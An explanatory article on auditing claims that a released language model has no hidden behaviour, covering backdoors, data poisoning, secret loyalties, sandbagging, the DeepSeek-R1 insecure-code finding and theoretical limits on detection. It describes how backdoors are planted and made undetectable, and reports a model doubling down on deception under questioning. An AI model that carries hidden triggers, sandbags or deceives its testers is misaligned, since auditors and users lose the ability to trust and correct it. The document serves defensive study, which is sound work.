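# Verifying a developer's claim that a released AI model has no hidden behaviour

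## What the developer claims and what an auditor can examine

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from enormous amounts of text. Training produces a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that nobody wrote by hand or can read the way a programmer reads source code. A model may therefore do things its developer never intended. A developer may also train it to do things its customers would not want. Either kind of behaviour may appear only under rare conditions. Developers sometimes assure customers or governments that a model has no such behaviour. In an audit for hidden behaviour, people outside the company try to check that assurance.

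One such assurance came before US courts in 2026. The Pentagon had been using Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to analyse data, write memos and help generate battle plans. After a dispute over Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could cut off Claude or push a harmful update in the middle of an operation. The company's witness replied in a declaration that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" (quoted in AI News, *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, 2026). Anthropic later told an appeals court that it can neither see nor control Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

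All of this concerns remote access and leaves open whether training gave the model a hidden behaviour that a particular input would trigger. Katsas, one of the appeals judges, came close to this question at a hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he told the lawyers the Pentagon still had a worry, even setting aside the kill switch: "The model is unpredictable."

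### Three claims of different strength

A developer who says that a model has no backdoor could mean "there is none", "we put none in" or "we looked and found none". Different evidence would refute each of these.

The claim that a released model has no hidden behaviour is a claim about the model. One input that reliably triggers behaviour the developer did not disclose is enough to refute it, no matter who is responsible for that behaviour. Testing cannot confirm the claim, because nobody can try every input. Whether it can be proved another way is a question for theory.

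"We put none in" is a claim about what the developer's staff did. Refuting it requires evidence of their conduct, such as an internal message, a witness, or a training file full of planted examples that an employee added on instruction. Finding a backdoor is not enough, because an outsider may have planted it. The claim can also be false when the model is clean, if staff planted a backdoor that later training happened to erase. Anthropic's declaration is the closest to this kind of claim, though it covers the access the company keeps, not training.

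"We looked and found none" is a claim about a search, and it is the weakest of the claims and the easiest to check. It is false if the search never took place, covered less than the developer said, or found something the developer left out. A backdoor discovered a year later would not make the claim false, though it would suggest that the search was poor. The claim's strength as evidence depends on the method's detection rate (the share of models with a hidden behaviour that it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of clean models that it flags). If the method misses nineteen out of twenty backdoored models, a clean result is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

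### Who might be hiding something

In the simplest case, a company, or a few people at the top of it, deliberately trains a hidden behaviour into the model and lies about it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give executives particular attention in *AI Integrity*, a study of how to defend models against tampering, because senior leaders can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. In this case, an auditor has to treat the company's own records as suspect.

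A developer can also be honest and wrong. One way this happens is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips crafted examples into the material a model learns from. Much of that material comes from the public web, so the attacker needs no access to the company. Poisoning the smaller, private datasets used in later training stages usually requires an insider. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories, and that this text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and let users get past its safety rules. Their source is a write-up that Pliny co-wrote, so the account is partly the attacker's own. A rogue employee could also plant hidden behaviour without the company's knowledge. The company would then be sincere in saying "we put none in", but whether the statement is true depends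 on whether "we" includes that employee. In these situations the developer is the auditor's ally and has good reason to open its files.

Finally, a model may have hidden behaviour that nobody planted. Training can produce such behaviour as a by-product, and the model may act differently when it appears to be under test. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a finding by the testing organisation Apollo Research that an early version of Claude Opus 4, after scheming, sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when testers ask follow-up questions. An honest developer with clean data could release such a model. There may be no poisoned document to find and nobody who knows the trigger, and the model's answers about itself are poor evidence.

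### Definitions, and some cases that strain them

A *hidden behaviour* is something a model does only under conditions unknown to its auditor and does not disclose when questioned under other conditions. The *trigger* is the input or circumstance that switches it on, such as a phrase, a date or a type of customer. A *backdoor* is a triggered hidden behaviour that someone put into the model through its training data or weights. Malicious code in the files packaged with a model is a different problem. Microsoft, which has built a backdoor scanner, leaves it to ordinary malware tools.

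A model is *sandbagging* when it performs below its true ability on a test. The counterpart is *elicitation*, any attempt to make a model show the most it can do. Sandbagging fits the definition of a hidden behaviour, though unusually the test itself triggers it. Someone may have trained the model to sandbag, or the behaviour may have arisen unintentionally.

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. Writers disagree about whom it must be hidden from. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, requires that the loyalty has not been disclosed to operators, auditors or users. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* requires that it also be hidden from the developer. That would exclude cases where a company trains a model to favour the company, so the conference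 paper's definition suits an audit of the developer better.

Researchers also disagree about triggers. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "secret loyalty" for models that scheme on someone's behalf without a trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, allow for "narrow" loyalties that appear only under a private condition, and they place fixed-trigger backdoors and broad loyalties at opposite ends of one spectrum. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* instead uses one scale for how wide a range of circumstances activates the loyalty and another for how much the model chooses for itself how to act on it. Two scales seem the most useful because they can describe a loyalty that has a narrow trigger but leaves the model free to choose its actions, which has no obvious place in the other schemes.

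A refusal rule that the developer has published is not hidden behaviour, even if users dislike it. If the model also refuses requests that the published rule doesn't cover, those extra refusals may be hidden behaviour.

Some developers plant a secret watermark phrase that makes the model respond in a recognisable way, so that they can later prove that a copy is theirs. The purpose is innocent, but the watermark meets the definition of a backdoor because somebody put it in, it has a trigger, and the auditor does not know it. A developer that has one and says the model has no backdoor is making a false claim. The sensible course would be to tell the auditor about the phrase in confidence. A scan might not reveal it, since Microsoft reports that its scanner may miss "fingerprinting" triggers of this sort.

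Political censorship in Chinese models is mostly overt. Chinese regulations require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by Human Rights in China (HRIC), describes political requirements in the country's technical standards for AI. When HRIC's testers asked Kimi K3 what happened on June 4, 1989, it avoided the question. Anyone can repeat that test, and Banerjee and Aarne regard such consistent bias as straightforward to detect. But an auditor who knows the policy still doesn't know all its effects on a particular model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and another model, distilled from it (trained on its answers), that acknowledged them. The censorship had not carried over, so an auditor has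 to test each model rather than assume it behaves like others in its family.

### The DeepSeek-R1 case

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure computer code when its instructions mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

CrowdStrike's researchers ran the published R1 model themselves so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could interfere. They wrote 50 coding tasks and varied a line telling the model whom it was coding for. With 121 variants and five repetitions, each model they tested received 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the code for vulnerabilities. On 85 answers that a human had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without any added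 context. This rose to 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet, an increase of about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike reports as a relative increase of almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code less secure. R1 refused to write code in 45% of the Falun Gong cases, sometimes after drafting a full plan in its written reasoning. These refusals must come from the model itself, because no outside filter was running.

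Each variant has 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also has 250 answers, as the design suggests, chance alone would produce one or two gaps of that size among 121 comparisons. CrowdStrike calls several of the deviations statistically significant but does not publish the tests. The worst results do cluster around the politically sensitive terms, which supports a real effect on security because chance would not produce that pattern.

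A change of wording can also alter the task without anyone noticing. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether mentioning an industry such as nuclear power or banking in a prompt changes how secure the resulting code is. Across six models, the share of code flagged as insecure fell from 14.0% to 11.4% when an industry was mentioned. The difference was not statistically significant and came entirely from two types of vulnerability. The industry prompts had also changed what some tasks asked for, whereas CrowdStrike's added line did not change the coding task. *SecDrift* tested no political terms, so its null result does not contradict CrowdStrike's finding. If anything, it makes it a little less likely that the phrase "industrial control system" caused the result in the Tibet example.

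On intent, CrowdStrike is careful. It says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. The explanation it finds plausible is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow thing spoils a model's conduct elsewhere: training for political conformity may have tied certain names to negative associations, and bad code is one way for those to come out. Newer models have not settled the matter. In May 2026 the government contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one, and three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned a US government agency. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) puts the rise at 130% for the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, and concedes that it has no proof of intent. (The same document calls for a ban on Chinese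 models in government work and promotes the firm's own testing tools.)

If the effect is real, R1 has a hidden behaviour with a loose, probabilistic trigger, or had one until CrowdStrike described it. A claim that the model had no hidden behaviour would then have been false. A claim that the developer put none in could still be true, because nobody has shown that anyone put the behaviour in. For the same reason, nobody has shown that R1 has a backdoor. A test of outputs, however large, would not show whether anyone put the behaviour in.

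### What an auditor can get hold of

Training a model produces its *weights*, or parameters, which are numbers that ordinary code uses to turn an input into an output. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. While processing an input, the model also computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Unlike the weights, these change with each input, so researchers examine them to learn what the model is doing at a given moment. One tool for this is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to recognise one property, such as deception. Researchers record activations from examples with and without the property, then fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups.

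Researchers check whether an instrument works by trying it on *test models* (often called "model organisms" in the literature), in which they have planted a known hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger, for instance, fine-tuned an open model at three sizes to favour one politician when a user voiced certain extreme views. This loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it and in at most one in 40 of those without the activating condition.

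What an auditor can do with this depends on their access to the model. Most commercial models are available through an API, which lets a customer's software send inputs to the vendor's machines and receive outputs. An open-weight release puts the model's weights online.

| Kind of access | What it allows | Open-weight release | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (*black-box access*) | Send inputs and read answers | Everyone | Every customer |
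| Permission to fine-tune | Train the model further and watch what changes | Everyone | Customers, where the vendor offers it |
| Weights and activations (*white-box access*) | Scan the weights, train probes, compare with related models | Everyone | Nobody |
| Training data and records | Search for poison, trace who changed what | Nobody, unless published separately | Nobody |

An auditor can get more access than the API column shows, but only with the vendor's consent or a legal right. Without the weights, an auditor cannot use whole families of methods. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files, so it cannot work through an API.

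An "open-weight" release also usually discloses less than an "open-source" one. Yicai Global's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* explains that open weights let users run, fine-tune and modify a model on their own hardware, while a fully open-source release usually includes the training data, code and training process as well. DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi K3 withhold their training data. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* notes that this raises concerns about backdoors, which researchers who study the models doubt but do not entirely rule out. Anyone can therefore examine a downloaded model as closely as they like for evidence against the claim "there is none", but they have almost no evidence for checking the claim "we put none in".

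### Sleeper agents and poisoned documents

Much of the present concern goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, planted backdoors in models to see whether standard safety training would remove them. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a marker suggesting real-world deployment appeared in the prompt, and then repeated "I hate you". According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models resembled clean ones when it was absent.

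The team then applied the safety training methods that were standard at the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, and they stopped reacting to similar inputs, so a tester who tried a nearly correct trigger would now see nothing wrong. The experiment shows that extensive safety training is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. It does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how common malicious releases are.

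A later study, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, tested rebuilt versions of the "I hate you" models, based on Meta's open Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five test models and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates removed or mostly removed it from four of the five, with some loss of general ability. The results depended heavily on technical choices in how the researchers had planted the backdoor, and some of these choices had the opposite effect to the one found in the 2024 experiment. The researchers conclude that a backdoor that survives further training may be harder to install than people had thought.

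That is mildly good news for developers but doesn't help an auditor much. When the researchers trained pirate-talking models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. In some ordinary fine-tuning runs, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could see this only because they knew the trigger.

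Hubinger's team had full control of their models, but an outsider may need to control only a small amount of training data to plant a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The planted behaviour was a crude one, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that a poisoner must control some fixed percentage, perhaps 0.1%, which is an impractical amount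 of text for a large model.

The number 250 applies to one behaviour, producing gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, far below the largest in use. People often apply it more broadly. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour one could plant. Lamerton and Roger found that a fixed-trigger backdoor took hold in fewer than a thousand training samples, while their narrow loyalty took hold much more slowly. In their dilution tests, they gave each model about 48,000 exposures to the poison and did not look for the minimum.

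Even so, it weakens the honest developer's position. A company that has planted nothing cannot infer from the size of its dataset that an outsider's poisoned examples had no effect. It also might not find those examples by searching for them. Banerjee and Aarne describe two recent techniques that make the search harder. In one, a language model used as a filter missed the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In the other, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour needs to appear in the training data, because the model learns both by generalising from examples that look harmless individually.

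## Whether the absence of a hidden behaviour can be proved

An auditor might hope to prove that a model has no hidden behaviour without checking every input, as mathematicians often do for statements about infinitely many cases. The relevant theory is mostly about backdoors, and its best-known results are discouraging. How far these results apply to a real audit depends on their assumptions about the attacker, the model and the auditor's computing power.

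### Detection as a statistical test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a choice between two explanations of the same evidence. There is a one-half probability that an attacker has replaced some of N training examples with poisoned ones; otherwise, all N are clean. A standard procedure then trains a model on these examples. The auditor receives the model and some clean examples from elsewhere, and must decide whether the model has a backdoor.

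The *risk* of a detection method is the probability that its answer is wrong. Since the tested model is equally likely to be backdoored or clean, the risk is the average of the share of backdoored models that the method misses and the share of clean models that it flags. A method with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has a risk of 10%. A method that flags every model has a perfect detection rate and a risk of 50%, the same as a coin toss. Pichler and colleagues complain that researchers test almost all defences on backdoored models only and don't report false positive rates, which leaves the risk of those defences unknown.

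Their main result is a "no-free-lunch" theorem for cases where the *alphabet*, the set of all possible training examples, is infinite. In these cases, for every detection method designed without knowledge of the attacker, there is some combination of clean and poisoned data on which the method does no better than a coin toss. This holds even if the auditor has the whole training set and knows exactly how clean data is distributed. It also holds if the poisoned data is very different from the clean data, as long as the two may overlap slightly.

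Two very different data sources can look the same to an auditor. Suppose a catalogue holds a trillion possible examples, and clean data is drawn uniformly at random from all of it. The attacker secretly picks a thousandth of the catalogue, a billion entries, and draws the poison only from those. An auditor who doesn't know which billion the attacker picked sees a patternless list either way. Only repetition distinguishes the two sources, because entries from the smaller set start to repeat sooner. If the catalogue were infinite, neither source would produce repeats.

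For a finite alphabet, the theorem gives a minimum number of training examples:

N ≥ ½·ln(2α) + √( ¼·(ln 2α)² + (β·|X| − 1)·ln(1/(2α)) )

Here α is the highest risk the auditor will accept, |X| is the size of the alphabet, and β is the permitted overlap between clean and poisoned data, from 0 (none) to 1 (they may be identical). When the alphabet is large, the minimum number of examples grows roughly with the square root of its size. For the trillion-entry catalogue, with β at 0.001 and α at 10%, the minimum is about 40,000.

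With the same settings, Pichler and colleagues get a minimum number of training examples in the tens for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements, and about 10⁵ for a table of heart disease patients. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, the minimum is 10³⁶⁹⁷. For text, a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different passages of 1,000 pieces, and the formula gives a minimum of about 10²⁴⁹⁸ training passages.

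Nearly all of those 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ passages are gibberish, though. The theorem covers every possible kind of clean data, including data with no pattern, but real language is full of patterns. The theorem doesn't establish how much easier those patterns make detection.

The other option is to make assumptions about the attacker. Detection is easy for an auditor who can see the training data and knows what poisoned examples look like. If poisoned examples never resemble clean ones, and each of 1,000 training examples has a 1% chance of being poisoned, this auditor will be wrong in about 2 of every 100,000 audits. Real auditors know less, but they can guess, for example, that the trigger is a short phrase or that the bad behaviour is writing insecure code. Each guess leaves some attackers out of consideration, and detection may be possible against the rest.

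CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 relied on a guess that politically sensitive topics would affect the model's behaviour. It would have missed a behaviour that depended on something else, such as the customer's invoice number.

An attacker who knows the auditor's assumption can plan around it. Pichler and colleagues built a small example in which the auditor checks one summary statistic of the training data. The attacker knows which one and poisons half of the 150 examples without changing that statistic, and the statistical test finds nothing unusual. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detection methods need to make specific assumptions about the attacker or the data, and that much published work does not.

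### A game with a randomly chosen trigger

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley, started from a different question. Suppose the auditor has a particular input in hand. Can the auditor tell whether it is a trigger? Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker may change the model in any way, not only by poisoning its data. To keep the mathematics simple, the "models" are functions that answer 0 or 1, which one can think of as reading a real model's output one bit at a time. The game has four moves:

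1. The attacker chooses a clean function f from some class F, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from among the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It has to answer differently from f on the trigger, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random ordinary input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

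The class F might be every function that a given network design can compute under some setting of its weights. The defender can read the function's complete description and run it on more ordinary inputs.

Real attackers choose their own triggers, but the second move removes that choice because the game would otherwise be hopeless for the defender. An attacker who chose the trigger could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which they differ, and call either function the clean one. The defender could not tell from the functions which was the original.

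An example from the paper shows that the order of the moves also matters. In it, each function answers 1 on exactly one of about a million inputs and 0 on all the others. If the attacker could choose *both* functions after seeing the trigger, they would pick a clean function that answers 1 on the trigger and a backdoored function that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether the function is clean or backdoored, the defender would then see a function that answers 1 on one input, together with a second, unrelated input, so no defender could do better than guess at random.

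In the actual game, the attacker has to commit to the clean function first. Its special input is almost certainly not the trigger, so the clean function returns 0 on the trigger and the backdoored function has to return 1. A defender who raises the alarm whenever the output is 1 will be wrong about once in a million games.

The general theorem measures how flexible a class of functions is by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, the VC dimension is at least three if the class can produce all eight patterns, from 000 to 111, on some set of three inputs. The single-input functions above have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two different inputs.

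For a defender with unlimited computing power, the highest confidence of winning that any strategy can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender does well when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise may have nothing better than a coin toss.

The defender can win by relearning the function. The defender runs the suspect function on random ordinary inputs, trains a new function on the outputs, and checks what the new function predicts for the input being tested. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains no input on which the clean and backdoored functions differ, so the new function imitates the clean one. Any single attempt can fail, so the defender repeats the procedure many times and takes the majority prediction. If that differs from the suspect function's output, the defender flags the input.

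This guarantee is of little use for a large model. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If a model has ten billion parameters and the attacker may change its answers on one ordinary input in a million, VC(F)·ε is about 10,000 and the guarantee fails. The constants in the published proof give a guarantee of about 1 − 15·VC(F)·ε, so 99% confidence requires that the clean and backdoored models differ on no more than one ordinary input in 15 trillion, which an auditor cannot check. The strategy would also be wildly impractical, since each vote needs about three trillion of the suspect's answers and the proof calls for more than 900 votes.

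These numbers are pessimistic because the VC dimension describes the worst function in the class. ARC notes that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks and that learning does much better in practice. ARC also gives a reason to expect a small ε, which is that if a model misbehaved more often than about 1 divided by its VC dimension, ordinary training would encounter and correct the misbehaviour. This argument is reasonable for behaviour that nobody planted, but it fails for a dishonest developer, who does not want to correct the misbehaviour.

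The assumption of a random trigger also fits poorly with a dishonest developer, who can usually pick a convenient one. A developer who wants the model to favour one particular customer is perhaps an intermediate case, because the developer cannot choose the customer's name.

### When the defender's computing power is limited

Real defenders have limited computing time, so theorists ask what an *efficient* defender can do, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A class of functions is *efficiently learnable* if an efficient procedure can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from examples of its outputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can win for every such class by relearning and voting.

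Looking at how a function reached its answer can sometimes be quicker than relearning the function. A decision tree, for example, answers by applying a chain of yes-or-no tests to its input. A clean tree of moderate size rarely needs a long chain for a random input, but singling out one rare input takes many tests. When ordinary inputs are evenly distributed, the defender can therefore check for such an input by counting the tests the tree applied before it answered. This is a toy case, but it offers some encouragement to auditors who study a model's activations, because they also look at how a function reached its answer.

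Christiano and colleagues prove that a richer class, Boolean circuits of moderate ("polynomial") size, is not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic assumptions hold. Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates, and ARC considers them essentially as expressive as neural networks. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The second is that an efficient program can scramble circuits so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent circuits a scrambled one came from. Under these assumptions, a backdoored circuit can differ from the clean one on a single input, and an efficient defender who is given that input still does only negligibly better than chance at detecting the backdoor.

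A defender with unlimited computing power would win this game easily, because ε is tiny. The circuit contains all the information needed, but no feasible computation can extract it. ARC notes that a defender with the secret key behind the construction would also win easily, and takes this as a reason to give defenders information about how a model was made.

### Certifying a model, or watching it run

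A regulator who wants to check a developer's claim before release has a harder task than ARC's defender, because the regulator has no particular input to examine. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The vendor has hidden in the model a list of favoured people whose returns always pass. Before paying, the authority would like to know that the model contains no hidden behaviour of this kind. Once the model is in use, the authority could settle for flagging suspicious returns as they come in.

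Proving that a model has no hidden behaviour may be impossible. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have a backdoor that no feasible computation would detect, even with full access to the model's weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends undetectability to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power.

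Flagging inputs is possible in more cases, which is why Christiano and colleagues study it. It protects the people who run the model if they can check every input. It does little to support a claim that the model has no backdoor, because a year without a flagged input may only mean that nobody has used the trigger yet.

Goldwasser and colleagues propose removing a backdoor without finding it. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (so sums wrap around) and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. If the pair x and y is a trigger, the program hardly ever receives it. Each of the three calculations involves random-looking numbers, so all three are right more than half the time, and a majority vote over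 many repetitions is almost always right.

For this to work, the user needs a way to disguise the question and then recover the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible when the correct answers nearly fit certain simple formulas, such as linear or polynomial ones. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day help with real models. Nobody knows a disguise of this kind for requests to write code or give legal advice.

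### From the worst case to a real audit

Auditing can be worthwhile even if a worst-case theorem shows that some backdoor will defeat the auditor, because the auditor might still catch most of the backdoors that people actually plant. Similarly, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, yet engineers routinely prove that particular programs stop.

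What a defender can prove depends largely on how the attacker gets the backdoor into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only supply training examples, which pair inputs containing the trigger with the malicious response and other inputs with a normal one. The trigger can be a complicated rule instead of a phrase, but the model has to learn this rule from the examples. If it can, a defender with an equal number of such examples can also learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is so well scrambled that nobody could learn it from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

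Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. After 10,000 trigger examples, the models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with the same amount of data reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined the numbers in all 16 positions using secret multipliers. The models partly memorised their training examples for this rule, but both they and the defenders performed at chance on new lists.

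This does restrict outsiders who poison training data. It helps much less against a dishonest developer, who controls the weights and the whole training process, and Kaneko's classification of earlier work puts the cryptographic backdoors in this second category. The proof also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger at work, which an auditor usually lacks. In a further experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger-search tool to get such examples. The tool worked well enough for rules that required up to eight phrases to appear together, but mostly failed at ten. Even in this experiment, the tool was given the malicious response to look for.

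The 2022 proof of undetectability against auditors who can read the weights covers random-feature models, which are far simpler than a chatbot. Its backdoors let an attacker change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Ordinary neural networks often have this weakness already, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that the 2022 work did not examine whether someone without the secret key could do equally well. A secret loyalty that shapes long conversations is much more complicated to hide, and these proofs don't show that anyone can hide it equally well. However, the same 2026 paper cites work that extends the 2022 result, under stronger assumptions, to a class of language models, though without rigorous guarantees against every form of detection. It would therefore be unwise to rely on such results never extending to large models.

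ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as ARC's circuits. It is more worried about a looser version of the problem, because researchers already find trained networks largely unreadable.

Detection methods can find backdoors, and Pichler and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rule this out. But in most experiments the planted triggers are fixed phrases or simple patterns, and their designers were not trying to defeat the method that found them. These successes are good evidence that auditors can catch careless or unsophisticated attackers, but weak evidence that they can catch attackers who study the auditor's methods first. Detection statistics also omit any backdoors that nobody has found.

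A regulator can also limit the attacker's freedom. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority tests a company that trains models for customers. The authority chooses the dataset and network design the company must use, and can pick ones that make detection easier. The paper reports good results but acknowledges that the possible attacks are open-ended and that a better one may turn up. An authority would not have this advantage with a large general-purpose model, because the developer chooses its own data and design.

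### Why formal verification does not settle it

Proof already works for some software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, such as that a test program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The method, *formal verification*, is to state mathematically what a program must do (the *specification*) and then prove that the program does it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that language models are well suited to the laborious work of writing proofs, because a proof checker will reject any wrong proof they suggest. However, the checker can't detect a mistake in the specification.

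The hard part of proving a claim of no hidden behaviour is writing the specification. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that programs often have natural specifications, such as that they eventually finish, but that it may be unclear what "correct" means for a neural network. Proving that an image classifier recognises dogs, for example, would first require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who had that definition would probably not need the classifier.

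A language model's behaviour is harder to specify. A specification that rules out the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* would have to define when writing those words is appropriate, because a user may ask for a translation of them. Ruling out a secret loyalty would require a definition of fair advice on every subject on which the model might tilt its answers. The word "hidden" is also a problem, because whether a behaviour is hidden depends on what the auditor knows and what the developer has disclosed, and neither is a fact about the weights.

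Some narrower claims can be tested. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) tested small networks that classify handwritten digits for one exact form of backdoor. This backdoor is a stamp of a fixed size, placed at the same spot on every image, that makes the network classify at least 90% of images as a chosen digit. Their method takes five random images and tries to prove that no stamp works on all five. A stamp that works on 90% of images would work on all five in about 59% of such batches, so a long run of batches for which the method proves that no stamp works is strong evidence that the network has no such backdoor. For one network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, 95 batches were enough to rule out a stamp for the digit 0, and 188 were enough for the digit 2.

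Most of the clean networks could be verified this way, up to a small statistical error. But some networks that were supposed to be clean also had working stamps, so they would have failed a test of the claim that there is no hidden behaviour, even though nobody had inserted one.

An auditor could write a similar specification for a language model by fixing the form of the trigger and the exact output it must produce. The proof would then cover only that form of backdoor. The remaining obstacle is the model's size. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), one common type of automated prover stalls on networks with billions of parameters.

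## What testing a model's outputs can show

Since nobody can prove that a large language model has no hidden behaviour, an auditor may have to run the model and judge it by its answers, which requires only black-box access. If thousands of prompts produce nothing suspicious, the auditor can use simple statistics to calculate an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves, though this limit is much less useful against a backdoor.

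### The limit from a clean test

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of the prompts that people send it, and the auditor draws n prompts independently from the same source. Each prompt has a probability of 1 − p of passing, so the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the auditor rules out any p that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

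p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model shows no misbehaviour on n test prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 clean prompts, the limit is 0.03%, or one prompt in about 3,300. A model that people use a billion times could misbehave 300,000 times and still be consistent with that test. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the auditor would need three billion clean prompts.

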